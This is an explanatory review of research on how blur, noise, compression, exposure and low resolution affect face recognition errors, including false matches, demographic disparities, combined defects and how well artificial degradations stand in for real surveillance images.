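Studies can appear to disagree because they tested different strengths of degradation. Grm and colleagues call the effect of reduced contrast marginal, while OODFace found it to be one of the more harmful corruptions for many models. The two studies agree where their settings overlap. At its mildest level, OODFace keeps 40% of the contrast, and every model scored at least 97%. Grm and colleagues still measured scores above 90% at a similar contrast. At its strongest level, OODFace keeps 5%, which squeezes the full range from black to white into about 13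 shades of grey. Fourteen of the 19 models then scored below 60%, but AdaFace still scored 98.4%.

### Why "blur is worse than compression" says little

A severity level of 3 for blur and a severity level of 3 for JPEG have nothing in common except the number. The researcher could make either degradation look worse by choosing stronger settings for it. The detailed OODFace results for AdaFace show how much the ranking depends on the range:

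| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 99.78% | 99.80% | 99.73% | 99.55% | 99.18% |
| Gaussian noise | 99.70% | 99.57% | 98.02% | 91.68% | 75.65% |
| Defocus blur | 99.82% | 99.70% | 97.38% | 86.78% | 74.87% |

A study that stopped at level 2 would have found defocus, noise and JPEG compression nearly harmless, with the best single score under defocus, while one that used only level 5 would have found that defocus and noise remove about half of the model's advantage over guessing. JPEG might well have done similar damage if the compression range had extended to the 512-byte images of Hurtik and Sochor.

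Whether defocus or pixelation hurts recognition more depends on which levels are compared. Averaged over the five levels, defocus lowered accuracy more for all 19 models. Both degradations average neighbouring pixels, but even the weakest defocus averages more of them (a disc of about 29) than the strongest pixelation (4 by 4 blocks, or 16). When these two settings are compared, the order reverses for all 19 models. ArcFace, for example, scored 96.3% under the strongest pixelation and 99.0% under the weakest defocus. The hard edges of the blocks may be the reason. The number of pixels averaged is only a rough measure of severity.

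The ranking of degradations by harm also depends on the model. With the same images and settings, Gaussian noise lowered average accuracy more than defocus for 16 of the 19 models. Defocus lowered it more for the other three, which include ArcFace and AdaFace.

Training can change the order even more. Kang and colleagues tested networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes calculated to fool the network. The table compares an ordinary network with one trained by an adversarial method called TRADES. Both use the same basic loss function, the formula whose value training is meant to minimise.

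| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on clean images | 99.53% | 90.65% |
| Loss under Gaussian noise | 17.8 points | 11.6 points |
| Loss under defocus blur | 11.9 points | 6.8 points |
| Loss under reduced contrast | 9.6 points | 24.2 points |

Contrast was the least harmful of the three corruptions for the ordinary network and by far the most harmful for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training is a poor remedy here because it lowered performance on clean images by nine points, but the reversal shows that a ranking of degradations depends on the trained network as well as on the degradations themselves. The ranking may also change if a developer adds blurred or noisy photographs to the training set, as both Karahan and colleagues and Grm and colleagues recommend.

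Software that repairs images before recognition has a similar effect. GFPGAN, a program that reconstructs damaged faces, raised average accuracy over the 19 models by 8.9 points under Gaussian noise and lowered it by 1.3 points under defocus. It lowered AdaFace's accuracy under defocus by 10.6 points, perhaps because it altered details that the model could still use.

A simple average over severity levels also gives every level equal weight, however common it is. Suppose that mild, moderate and severe blur add 0, 1 and 20 percentage points to the miss rate, and that the same levels of compression add 0, 0 and 40. The simple averages are 7 points for blur and 13.3 for compression. At an entrance where 90% of images have mild blur, 9% moderate and 1% severe, and compression is always mild, blur adds 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.29 points and compression adds nothing. Blur therefore does more harm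 there, despite its lower average. On an identity card whose portraits all have severe compression, compression adds 40 points, which is more than blur adds at any level.

A more useful comparison fixes the drop in accuracy and reports how strong each degradation must be to cause it. The detailed OODFace figures allow a rough version of this. The next table gives, for each model, the two neighbouring settings between which accuracy fell to one percentage point below its clean score. Noise is on the scale from 0 to 255.

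| Model | Radius of defocus disc | Gaussian noise (σ) | JPEG quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceNet | 4 to 6 pixels | 20 to 31 | 10 to 7 |
| ArcFace | 3 to 4 pixels | 20 to 31 | 10 to 7 |
| AdaFace | 4 to 6 pixels | 31 to 46 | below 7 |

An engineer can convert the disc radius into a share of the distance between the eyes, then compare such limits with what a camera produces. If the camera never saves images below a JPEG quality of 50 but often misses focus, focus deserves attention first. A laboratory could produce better limits by using the miss rate at a fixed threshold and testing more closely spaced levels of degradation. Even then, each limit would hold only while the other defects stay small. Sarıtaş and Ekenel found that degradations that are negligible alone can significantly lower accuracy in combination.

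## Do poor images cause false matches, and for whom?

A false match can send the police after an innocent person. The Innocence Project, a US group that works to free wrongly convicted people, has counted at least seven people misidentified through face recognition, six of them Black, according to Cuellar and colleagues. The results of two experiments appear to conflict on whether poor images make such errors more likely. Cuellar and colleagues found that false positives were most common near the original image quality and became rarer as images got worse. Bhatta and colleagues found that blur and low resolution raised the rate of false positive identifications, to more than 10% in one condition.

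### Two meanings of "false positive"

The two groups defined a false positive differently. Cuellar and colleagues used the fixed threshold that the software's developers recommend. The system returned every gallery face that reached it, and each returned face that belonged to someone else was a false positive. Bhatta and colleagues used no threshold. Everyone they searched for was in the gallery, and they counted a false positive when someone else's photograph scored higher than the person's own highest-scoring gallery photograph.

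Suppose a clean probe scores 0.70 against the right person and 0.30 against the most similar stranger, and heavy blur lowers these scores to 0.26 and 0.28. With a fixed threshold of 0.40, the system returns nobody, which is a miss but not a false positive. If the system instead ranks candidates without a threshold, the stranger comes first. Bhatta and colleagues count this as a false positive, even though the stranger's score also fell. Under NIST's definitions, their figure is a miss rate (FNIR) for a search that returns one candidate with no threshold, because the false positive rate (FPIR) covers only searches for people who are not in the gallery.

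The results agree once the definitions are clear. Bhatta and colleagues report that blur and lower resolution reduced the right people's scores but barely changed those of the best-scoring strangers. Pangelinan and colleagues also used real portraits, and their fixed threshold gave the same pattern as Cuellar's. The system accepted 0.1% to 0.3% of unenrolled people with undegraded probes and 0.0% with blurred or lower-resolution probes.

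If a person is not in the database, a search without a score threshold returns other people's faces, however good the image is. King (2023), a researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, searched for his own face in the MORPH collection, which does not include him. The ten best candidates scored between 0.33 and 0.37, on a scale where a likely match scores above 0.7. An investigator who saw the faces without the scores would have had ten false leads.

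Whether a poor probe image leads to the wrong person depends largely on how the system handles low match scores. A strict fixed threshold discards candidates with low scores, while a ranked list still includes them.

### The experiment with generated faces

Cuellar and colleagues generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3, a program that makes realistic pictures of people who do not exist. They removed children and pictures that the editing software could not process, which left 44,438. For each run, they drew a gallery of 167 faces, meant to match the gender and racial make-up of the United States, and searched it with 167 degraded faces. Of these, 83 showed a face that was also in the gallery and 84 did not. They used RetinaFace to detect faces and an ArcFace model to recognize them, and repeated the process 256 times with new samples.

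They varied five factors, one at a time. The pictures were 1,024 pixels wide.

| Factor | Settings | Effect on misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motion blur | Horizontal, 20 to 100 pixels long | Large |
| Resolution | Reduced to between 64% and 1% of the original | Large |
| Pose | Five settings on each side of the original | Large |
| Contrast | Pixel values multiplied by 0.25 to 4 | Smaller |
| Brightness | 25 to 100 added to every pixel | Smaller |

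False positives generally peaked when images were near their original quality. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that degradation lowers similarity scores between images of different people as well as between images of the same person, so fewer strangers reach the threshold. But they also report that low contrast and high brightness could produce many false positives, which does not fit that explanation.

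Error rates were higher for women and for Black people. Black women tended to have the most false positives, and white men often had the fewest. Asian and Black women had more misses than other groups. As degradation increased, the groups differed less in false positives and more in misses.

The highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate, and Cuellar and colleagues conclude that false positives are rarer. That is probably true of single comparisons but not necessarily of searches. Their counting rules appear to treat each comparison with a stranger as a separate chance of error, which gives 27,806 comparisons between different people per run and 83 between images of the same person. If each comparison with a stranger independently had a 0.01% chance of a false match, a search would return at least one stranger 1.7% of the time among 167 people but 73% of the time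 among 12,926, the size of Pangelinan and colleagues' largest galleries.

### How far its conclusions hold

The results of Cuellar and colleagues are neither a lower nor an upper bound on the accuracy to expect in practice, because they contain two opposing biases whose sizes nobody has measured. The software compared images even when it had detected no face in them, which lowers accuracy. The gallery also held each mated probe's own original, which makes misses rarer than they would be in practice. Cuellar and colleagues call their results a lower bound because of the first bias.

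Pose is a further problem because the editing program rebuilds the whole face before turning it, so even a face "turned" by zero degrees differs from its original. Cuellar and colleagues corrected for this by shifting the whole error curve by a constant. This correction aligns the starting points but cannot show whether stronger edits also changed the person's apparent identity.

The small gallery limits the findings on false positives more than those on misses, because a gallery of 167 has few chances to contain a lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews evidence that a larger gallery raises the score of the best-scoring stranger and leaves mated scores largely unchanged. In one study it describes, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of gallery size as the gallery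 grew from 1,000 to 64,000 people.

The gallery's composition also affects how often false matches occur. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) reports that false matches were about a tenth as common across demographic groups as within them. If Cuellar and colleagues scaled the census shares to their three racial groups, a typical gallery had about 127 white, 27 Black and 13 Asian faces. A Black woman's probe would then be compared with only about 13 other Black women, and a white woman's with about 64 white women. Black women still had more false positives, so the gap might be even larger with a balanced gallery.

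But the gap could partly come from the generator. Only 2,298 of the 44,438 faces were Black, and the researchers used a setting that reduces variety among the generated faces. If the generator makes Black women look more alike than real Black women do, the face recognition software will confuse them more often. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may produce a narrow range of faces.

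Software called FairFace also assigned the race and gender labels, and the researchers treated those labels as correct. Random labelling mistakes would mix the groups and usually make the differences between them look smaller, while mistakes that depend on appearance could make the differences look smaller or larger. The researchers also merged faces labelled "Indian" and "Asian" into one group, so a single rate covers people who may differ a good deal in skin tone and features.

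Cuellar and colleagues contradict their results when they write in the discussion that false positives and false negatives both increase with degradation. Later in the discussion they warn, consistent with their results, that false positives are most likely when image quality looks ideal.

They also conclude that face recognition remains substantially more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even on the worst images and for the most affected groups. Their table compares these error rates:

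| Error | Firearms | Fingerprints | Face recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False negatives | 0.37% | 7.5% | 0.06% |
| False positives | 1.01% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The comparison only weakly supports using face recognition on poor images. The face recognition figures come from a NIST test of good images, so they do not support a claim about bad ones. The false positive rate of one in a million also depends on the chosen threshold, and at that rate a search of 12 million people would return an average of 12 strangers. A fingerprint or firearm examiner judges far fewer candidates. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that critics have questioned the forensic studies' methods.

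### Blur in a ranked search

Bhatta and colleagues avoided the problem of generated faces by using MORPH, whose police-style portraits come with recorded race and sex. They had images of 8,839 Black men, 8,835 white men, 5,928 Black women and 2,798 white women. They blurred the probes with σ from 1 to 5 pixels, or shrank them from 224 pixels wide to 84, 56, 42 or 28, and left the gallery unchanged. They ran the ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace models.

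With ArcFace, a stranger outranked the right person in more than 1% of searches for both Black and white women at the strongest blur, and in more than 10% at 28 by 28 pixels. Differences between men and women were much larger than those between Black and white people. The other two models showed the same general pattern, although their training takes image quality into account. The researchers aligned all the faces beforehand, so these figures exclude detection and alignment failures.

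The groups had different numbers of people and photographs, so Bhatta and colleagues compared them using equal galleries of 2,797 people per group, with one photograph per person. They measured the separation between mated and best-stranger scores as d′, the difference between the two means divided by a typical standard deviation. With ArcFace and undegraded probes, d′ in the original galleries was 7.28 for white women and 6.93 for Black women. In the equal galleries it was 6.84 and 6.82, so nearly all of the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The men still had higher values, 8.43 for white men and 9.55 for Black men.

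In many investigations the enrolled photograph is also poor. Pangelinan, King and Bowyer studied this case in *When Probe and Gallery are Low Quality*, a paper at the Computer Vision Foundation's *5th Workshop on Image/Video/Audio Quality Assessment in Computer Vision* (2026). According to the rest of its title, accuracy fell and demographic disparities grew in one-to-many identification. Elsewhere, Pangelinan and colleagues cite this paper and two earlier studies, including that of Bhatta and colleagues, as evidence that false positive identification rates can exceed 20% when the probe, the gallery or both are poor.

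### When two images share a defect

Poor quality can also raise the similarity score between two strangers if both photographs have the same defect. Grother (2021), in *NIST Quality Evaluations*, names overexposure as one cause of false matches. He attributes most false matches to biological similarity between two people, which a better camera cannot remove. He also notes that small faces raise the rates of both false matches and misses. This is consistent with Bhatta and colleagues' results because they shrank only the probe.

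In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022), Wu, Albiero and colleagues measured the effect of exposure in 127,319 MORPH portraits. In one example, the similarity score between two different people was 0.005 in well-exposed photographs and 0.339 in underexposed ones. Very dark and very bright face images contain less of the detail that distinguishes people.

The researchers set one threshold for everyone, at which one in 10,000 pairs of different white men matched falsely. The table gives false matches per million comparisons for ArcFace. "Extreme" means both faces were very bright for the white groups or very dark for the Black groups.

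| Group | Both of middle brightness | Both extreme | One dark, one bright |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 96 | 255 | 52 |
| White women | 359 | 1,014 | 166 |
| Black men | 374 | 462 | 168 |
| Black women | 3,273 | 5,188 | 1,362 |

In every group, false matches were more common when both photographs had the same extreme exposure and less common when their exposure differed. This helps explain why Cuellar and colleagues found fewer false positives in most conditions. They degraded only the probe, which usually made it less like the good photographs in the gallery. Similar exposure does not explain the exception they found for bright and low-contrast probes, because the gallery had no degraded images for those probes to resemble.

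Wu and colleagues did not alter any photographs, so other differences between the dark and bright portraits could have contributed to their results. A controlled test would use the same pairs throughout and darken both images in steps.

### How equal damage produces unequal errors

A degradation can lower everyone's scores by the same amount and still cause more errors in one group. Suppose mated scores average 0.70 in group A and 0.62 in group B, both with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.40 for everyone.

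| Fall in every mated score | Group A missed | Group B missed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.3 points |
| 0.20 | 15.9% | 42.1% | 26.2 points |
| 0.50 | 97.7% | 99.7% | 2.0 points |

Group B's scores start closer to the threshold, so moderate blur pushes many more of them below it. At severe blur the system misses nearly everyone, and the difference between the groups' miss rates almost disappears. A study could report a widening or a narrowing gap depending on which blur levels it tested. The ratio of the two miss rates falls throughout, from about 10 to almost 1, so the result also depends on whether the study reports differences or ratios. The same arithmetic may explain why group differences in false positives shrank in Cuellar's experiment, since the rates themselves were falling towards zero.

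Real demographic groups differ in how well their scores separate, even before images are blurred. Bhatta and colleagues compared the score that only one in 1,000 mated searches fell below with the score that only one in 1,000 top-scoring strangers exceeded. With ArcFace and equal galleries, the gap between these scores was about 0.06 for both groups of men, 0.018 for white women and −0.044 for Black women. The negative gap means that the tails overlapped. The order of Black and white women reversed with the other two models. Each group had 2,797 people, so each tail depends on about three of them. The evidence that women had smaller gaps than men is therefore stronger than the evidence about which group of women had the smaller gap.

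A single threshold also gives groups different false match rates. NIST illustrates this with an algorithm whose miss and false positive rates differ between two demographic groups at the same threshold. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends heavily on the software. In the table from Wu and colleagues, Black women had 34 times as many false matches as white men with ArcFace at middle brightness. With a commercial product tested in the same way, Black women had about 2.7 times as many as white men, and Black men had only about a third as many.

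### Compression by skin type and facial features

Degradation may also remove more identifying information from some faces than from others. *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?* (Yucer, Poyser and colleagues, 2022) tested this with JPEG compression. The study sorted faces by visible features, such as skin type, nose shape and eyelids, instead of by race. For most categories it used 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person, and compressed both photographs in each pair. The table shows accuracy for the six skin types, from lightest to darkest. The last column is for a model trained on images compressed to the same level.

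| Skin type | Uncompressed | JPEG quality 15 | Quality 10 | Quality 5 | Quality 5, compressed training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92.9% | 86.9% | 84.7% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 68.5% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 86.1% | 81.0% | 67.1% | 79.9% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 83.5% | 67.3% | 79.2% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 86.0% | 80.2% | 60.3% | 77.0% |
| 6 | 94.8% | 86.6% | 79.4% | 61.8% | 77.7% |

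On uncompressed images, accuracy was higher for the two darkest skin types than for three of the four lighter ones. At quality 5 it was lowest for the two darkest types, so accuracy on good images did not predict which groups compression would affect most. Type 1 went from the lowest accuracy to the highest, but some of its percentages are impossible with 6,000 pairs, so it probably had fewer. At quality 95, false matches did not change noticeably for any group.

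Yucer and colleagues found that false matches increased with compression, most in pairs of faces with darker skin and related features. For pairs that included skin type 5, the average increase at quality 5 was about 16 to 18 percentage points. Cuellar and colleagues found the opposite in most conditions, and the results may differ because Yucer and colleagues compressed both images. But Yucer and colleagues do not explain how they set the threshold. If they re-tuned it for each compression level, the lower threshold could have caused part of the increase.

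Training data did not account for the differences. The model behind the table was trained on images of 28,000 people, 7,000 from each of four racial groups, but accuracy still fell more for darker skin types. Training on compressed images raised average accuracy across all 21 feature categories at quality 5 from 66.5% to 80.4%, but the standard deviation between categories barely changed, from 3.85 to 3.81 points. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* similarly reports that training on low-resolution faces improved average accuracy without reducing demographic bias.

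One possible cause is that JPEG usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, because human eyes notice colour detail less. When Yucer and colleagues kept the colour at full resolution, the standard deviation of false match rates between categories fell from 3.91 to 3.28 in one test and from 0.91 to 0.81 in another. In their abstract, they present the first reduction, about 16%, as an improvement in the false match rate itself. Colour storage seems to contribute to the gap between categories, but most of the gap remained when colour was kept at full resolution.

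Other compression methods also affect groups unequally. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) tested nine methods based on neural networks and found that they preserved African people's skin and hair types and Asian people's eye types less well. Balancing the training data did not remove the bias. The study measured visible traits, so it does not show how many recognition errors would follow.

Hurtik and Sochor found that compressing portraits to 1,024 bytes widened the differences in recognition errors between groups but hardly changed the ranking of the groups. According to InsightFace's *August 2026 Face Recognition Papers* (2026), a summary by a face recognition developer, most formats widened the gap in equal-error rates by no more than 1.7 percentage points. JPEG 2000, an older format, widened it by 3.4 to 5.0 points. Hurtik and Sochor calculated a separate equal-error rate for each group, which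 in effect gives each group its own threshold. A system with one threshold for everyone could have larger gaps.

### Skin tone, exposure and the causes that remain

A controlled experiment can show that blur or compression caused more extra errors in one group than in another, but not why, because researchers change the blur or compression and not the people. Women and men, for example, may differ in hairstyle, make-up and face size, and two groups may also have been photographed with different cameras or lighting.

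Exposure is one cause that researchers can partly separate from skin tone. In the MORPH portraits that Wu and colleagues studied, average face brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 was 139 for Black men, 144 for Black women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. The same lighting therefore left more Black faces too dark and more white faces too bright. Adding 50 to every pixel in these portraits would make many white faces nearly pure white and could bring some dark faces into a better brightness range. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the lighting for each person.

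Overexposure seems to make face recognition miss some true matches for white women. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) found that white women in MORPH had lower mated scores (similarity scores for two photographs of the same person) than Black women. When they selected 1,000 pairs from each group whose two photographs had almost the same face brightness, the difference between the groups, measured by d′, fell by 46.8%. Choosing pairs by how brightness varied across the face reduced it by up to 57.6%. Average scores rose in both groups. Photographs with matching brightness may also come from the same camera or from closer dates, so lighting may not explain all of the improvement.

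Brightness explains much less of the gap in false matches. With ArcFace, Black women had far more false matches than white men even when both photographs were of medium brightness. Skin tone alone does not seem to explain false matches either. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), people rated the skin tone of Black men in MORPH, and the ratings were almost the same for ordinary non-mated pairs as for those with unusually high scores. If darker skin caused false matches, darker ratings should have been more common among the high-scoring pairs. However, the study compared skin tone only among Black men, few of whom had light skin.

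The order of the groups can also change with the task. InsightFace describes UFPR-PEs, a test built from public videos of 5,103 Brazilian politicians who had stated their race or colour in electoral records. The right person came first in 99.97% of searches with easy images and in 19.1% with hard ones. Gaps between the groups widened on the hard images, but the order of the groups depended on whether the searches included unenrolled people.

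## Do artificial degradations predict what happens with really poor images?

A surveillance picture can be blurred, dark, noisy and compressed at once. A test that adds one defect to a good portrait can mislead because defects may do more harm together than their separate effects suggest, and because a defect added by software may differ from one produced by a camera.

### When defects combine

Suppose a system misses 1% of mated pairs on clean images, 2% with blur and 3% with noise. Blur adds 1 percentage point and noise adds 2, so adding the effects predicts 4% for images with both. If the system actually misses 20%, blur and noise interact, which means that the harm from one depends on the presence of the other. The size of the interaction is

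interaction = both − blur only − noise only + clean = 20 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 16 percentage points

The decision threshold alone can produce an interaction between blur and noise. If mated scores have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold is fixed at 0.40, and blur and noise each lower every score by 0.10, the system misses 0.1% of clean pairs, 2.3% with either defect and 15.9% with both. Adding the separate effects predicts only 4.4%. The reductions in score add up, but misses rise by more than the sum of the two effects because the first defect uses up part of the margin above the threshold, so the second pushes many more scores below it. Researchers can recognise this case by reporting the average score for each condition as well as the misses.

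Degradations can also interact in the pixels, so two laboratories could apply the same two operations at the same strengths but in a different order and get quite different images. For example, a Gaussian blur of 2 pixels averages independent noise, which cuts its standard deviation to about a seventh. Noise of σ = 32 therefore falls to about 4.5 if the blur is applied after it, but all the noise remains if the blur is applied first.

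### Long chains of operations

Sarıtaş and Ekenel ran the largest test of combinations described here. They applied their five operations in the order exposure, blur, shrinking, noise and JPEG compression, and tested one ArcFace model at thresholds fixed on clean images. For each setting, they compared the accuracy when it was applied alone with the average accuracy over the combinations that included it.

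| Operation | Applied alone | Averaged over combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | Slight loss at γ = 8 only | Growing loss towards both dark and bright |
| Blur | Almost no loss | Clear loss, especially with both images degraded |
| Shrinking | Loss mainly at a factor of 8 | Steady loss as the factor rises |
| Noise | Loss mainly at σ = 64 | Loss above σ = 16 |
| JPEG compression | Sharp loss below quality 8 | Steady loss as quality falls |

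Blur is the clearest example of an effect that testing one degradation at a time would miss. Blur alone hardly affected accuracy, but when it was combined with other degradations, accuracy fell as round blurs grew wider.

The averages do not show which operations interact. Of the 11,760 combinations, 83% include four or five operations and only 311 include exactly two. A low average for blur therefore comes mostly from images that are also noisy, compressed, shrunk or badly exposed, and the cause could be blur with noise, blur with shrinking, or an interaction among three operations.

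The rule that excluded combinations with more than one extreme setting also distorts comparisons between settings, because each extreme setting is averaged only over milder settings of the other degradations. Suppose blur has no effect, while noise lowers accuracy by 0 points when absent, 0 when mild and 30 when extreme. With no blur or mild blur, the average loss across the three noise settings is 10 points. Extreme blur can be combined only with no noise or mild noise, so its average loss is 0 and it would seem to improve accuracy by 10 points.

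Isolating the interaction between blur and noise requires only four results: clean, blur alone, noise alone and both, with everything else unchanged. Sarıtaş and Ekenel's runs include the equivalent results for every pair of operations, and their published code would let others extract them.

Another option is to test a few realistic sequences of degradations. In *Quantifying the impact of image degradation on Deep Learning models*, Carneiro, who works at a police forensic institute in Brasília, and Vidal built six sequences to match particular situations. For a distant suspect at night, they blurred, darkened, shrank and then compressed the photograph. Some sequences differ by a single step, such as a version of the night-time sequence without compression. Comparing the two shows how compression affects an image that is already blurred, dark and small. This design answers a practical question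 with far fewer runs, but it doesn't test situations outside the list.

### What happens inside a camera

Physics fixes the order of events in a camera. The air and the lens blur the light, and people may move while the shutter is open. The sensor then divides the image into pixels and adds noise. Next, the camera's processor fills in missing colours, smooths the noise, sharpens edges and adjusts the brightness. Compression comes last. A good portrait has already been through all these steps in favourable conditions, and a researcher who degrades it applies new operations to the finished image.

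Sarıtaş and Ekenel's chain roughly follows the camera's order but leaves out the camera's processing, which can change a defect considerably. Independent noise added to a finished photograph looks like fine specks. In-camera smoothing turns such specks into soft patches and may also remove skin texture, while sharpening can add bright outlines around facial features.

Darkness is the simplest example of the difference. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about the square root of the average. A pixel that collects an average of 10,000 photons varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects an average of 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. If a researcher darkens a finished portrait to a hundredth of its brightness, the variation stays at 1%, apart from rounding. The edited portrait is as dark as one taken in a hundredth of the light, but has only a tenth of the percentage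 variation.

Shrinking an image has a similar flaw. Cuellar and colleagues consider averaging neighbouring pixels the best approximation to a true loss of optical resolution, but averaging also removes much of the noise, whereas a face that is small because it is distant keeps the full noise of every pixel.

These differences might not affect a network's output, so they do not prove that tests on edited images give wrong results about recognition. Only a comparison with native low-quality images can show whether the results are wrong.

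### What counts as agreement

A simulation can agree with reality to different degrees. The next table gives invented miss rates for two recognition models, A and B, as the distance between the eyes falls from 40 to 10 pixels.

| Images | A, 40 pixels | A, 10 pixels | B, 40 pixels | B, 10 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captured by the camera | 3% | 23% | 6% | 36% |
| Simulation X | 1% | 21% | 2% | 32% |
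| Simulation Y | 1% | 4% | 2% | 9% |

Neither simulation gives the right error rates. Simulation X correctly gives the effect of losing pixels on those rates, 20 percentage points for A and 30 for B, so an operator could use it to decide whether to move the camera closer. Simulation Y only ranks A ahead of B, which is enough for choosing between them. To be useful for forecasting misses, a simulation would have to match the error rates in the first row.

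Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, measured agreement in this way for generated faces that had not been deliberately degraded. They ran 24 models on 12 collections of generated faces and seven of real ones. They compared the order of the models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The two best collections, MorphFace and Vec2Face, averaged 0.87 across four error measures. ControlFace10k, a collection designed for testing, averaged −0.52.

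Error rates on two collections can correlate well even when the collections rank the models differently. Equal-error rates on the collection SynMulti-PIE had an average ordinary correlation of 0.85 with those on the real collections, but a rank correlation of −0.10. A few very weak models that do badly everywhere could explain this, since they raise the ordinary correlation even when the good models come out in the wrong order. Agreement was also poorer at strict thresholds. For MorphFace, the ordinary correlation fell from 0.98 for equal-error rates to 0.78 for misses at a threshold that allowed no false matches.

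Realistic appearance was also a poor guide. A collection called CemiFace was closer to real photographs than MorphFace or Vec2Face on a standard measure of similarity between image sets, but it ranked the models less well.

### Shrunken faces and faces that were always small

Most low-resolution images used in research were made by shrinking photographs taken in controlled settings, according to *On Low-Resolution Face Recognition in the Wild* (Li, Prieto and colleagues, 2018). The paper also describes SCface and UCCS, two of the best-known collections of images that were low-quality when captured.

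| Collection | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| SCface | 130 people, photographed with a good camera and with five surveillance cameras indoors |
| UCCS | Students on a campus path, photographed from 100 to 150 metres |
| TinyFace | 169,403 small faces from web pictures, 20 by 16 pixels on average |
| QMUL-SurvFace | Surveillance faces, including 220,890 training images of 5,319 people |
| IJB-S | Over 30 hours of surveillance video and good gallery pictures of about 200 people |
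| LRFID | 100 people in six poses, seen through turbulent air |

Images that are poor when captured usually have other defects besides small size. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) lists lighting, expression, covered faces, background clutter and compression as difficulties in the QMUL-SurvFace dataset. When a system fails on such images, it is therefore hard to tell which factor was responsible, a problem that controlled degradation was meant to remove.

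Cheng, Zhu and Gong (2018), in *Low-Resolution Face Recognition*, built TinyFace and compared it with an artificial counterpart. They made the counterpart by shrinking ordinary web photographs to 20 by 16 pixels, matching the number of people and images in TinyFace. The table gives the share of searches in which the right person appeared among the top candidates.

| Model and measure | TinyFace | Shrunken photographs |
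| --- | --- | --- |
| VggFace, first place | 30.4% | 34.8% |
| CentreFace, first place | 32.1% | 39.2% |
| VggFace, top 20 | 40.4% | 46.8% |
| CentreFace, top 20 | 44.5% | 63.4% |

The shrunken photographs ranked the two models correctly, but they made recognition look easier and exaggerated the difference between the models. CentreFace led by about 4 percentage points in top-20 accuracy on TinyFace and by almost 17 on the shrunken photographs. However, the two collections show different people in different pictures. Tiny faces in web pictures often belong to people in the background who were not posing, so some of the difference between the two sets of results may come from head angle or lighting instead of unrealistic shrinking.

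*Low Resolution Face Recognition in Surveillance Systems* (2014) examined camera type, distance and resolution. According to a survey by Li and colleagues, shrunken pictures were poor substitutes for captured ones here too, at both distances tested. Peng (2016) also showed that real and shrunken low-resolution images differ, and named misalignment as one of the most important problems.

An engineer who tests only on shrunken images could also install software that makes recognition of really poor images worse. Super-resolution software enlarges a small image and fills in plausible detail. *An evaluation of super resolution for face recognition* found that it improved recognition of shrunken images but brought limited improvement on realistic surveillance images. On TinyFace, Cheng and colleagues found that three such programs reduced accuracy. CentreFace put the right person first in 32.1%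 of searches without them and in 26.0% to 29.4% with them.

### A training method that won one test and lost the other

*Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, by Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute, gives the clearest recent example of a result on artificially degraded images that did not hold for really poor ones. The researchers trained a compact network, EdgeFace-S, on ordinary photographs. They then trained further copies on photographs shrunk to 56, 28 or 14 pixels and then enlarged to 112.

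The researchers tested every copy on three standard collections, with one image in each pair artificially shrunk, and then on TinyFace. The synthetic test measures the percentage of pairs classified correctly. The TinyFace test is a search among about 157,000 images, scored by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a person's other pictures appear near the top of the results. They aligned the TinyFace images in two ways, with a learned aligner called DFA and with simpler padded crops.

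| Training photographs | Synthetic accuracy | TinyFace mAP, DFA | TinyFace mAP, padded crops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 78.85% | 52.55 | 47.24 |
| Shrunk to 56 pixels | 80.25% | 54.68 | 49.31 |
| Shrunk to 28 pixels | 80.74% | 49.31 | 48.51 |
| Shrunk to 14 pixels | 79.67% | – | 45.67 |

The 28-pixel training performed best on synthetic images. On native images with DFA, it performed worst of those tested, and the milder 56-pixel training performed best. The reversal was weaker with padded crops, where the 28-pixel training still beat ordinary training and came second to the 56-pixel training.

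The two tests use different measures, so only the order of the training methods can be compared, not the scores. That order calls for some caution because the number 49.31 appears twice, for different models under different alignments, and the 28-pixel model gained only 0.8 points from DFA while the ordinary and 56-pixel models gained more than 5. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. But another measure gives the same order. With DFA, the right person was among the first five candidates in 64.1% of searches with the 28-pixel model, 66.6% with the ordinary model and 68.2% with the 56-pixel model.

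Luevano and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to unrealistic degradation, because all the models they compared used the same alignment. That argument is incomplete, because the same aligner can suit one model better than another, and the size of the reversal changed with the aligner. Bad alignment and unrealistic degradation may well interact. Only four of 12 combinations of shrinking and enlarging methods converged stably in training, so it would also help to know how much the results vary between repeated runs.

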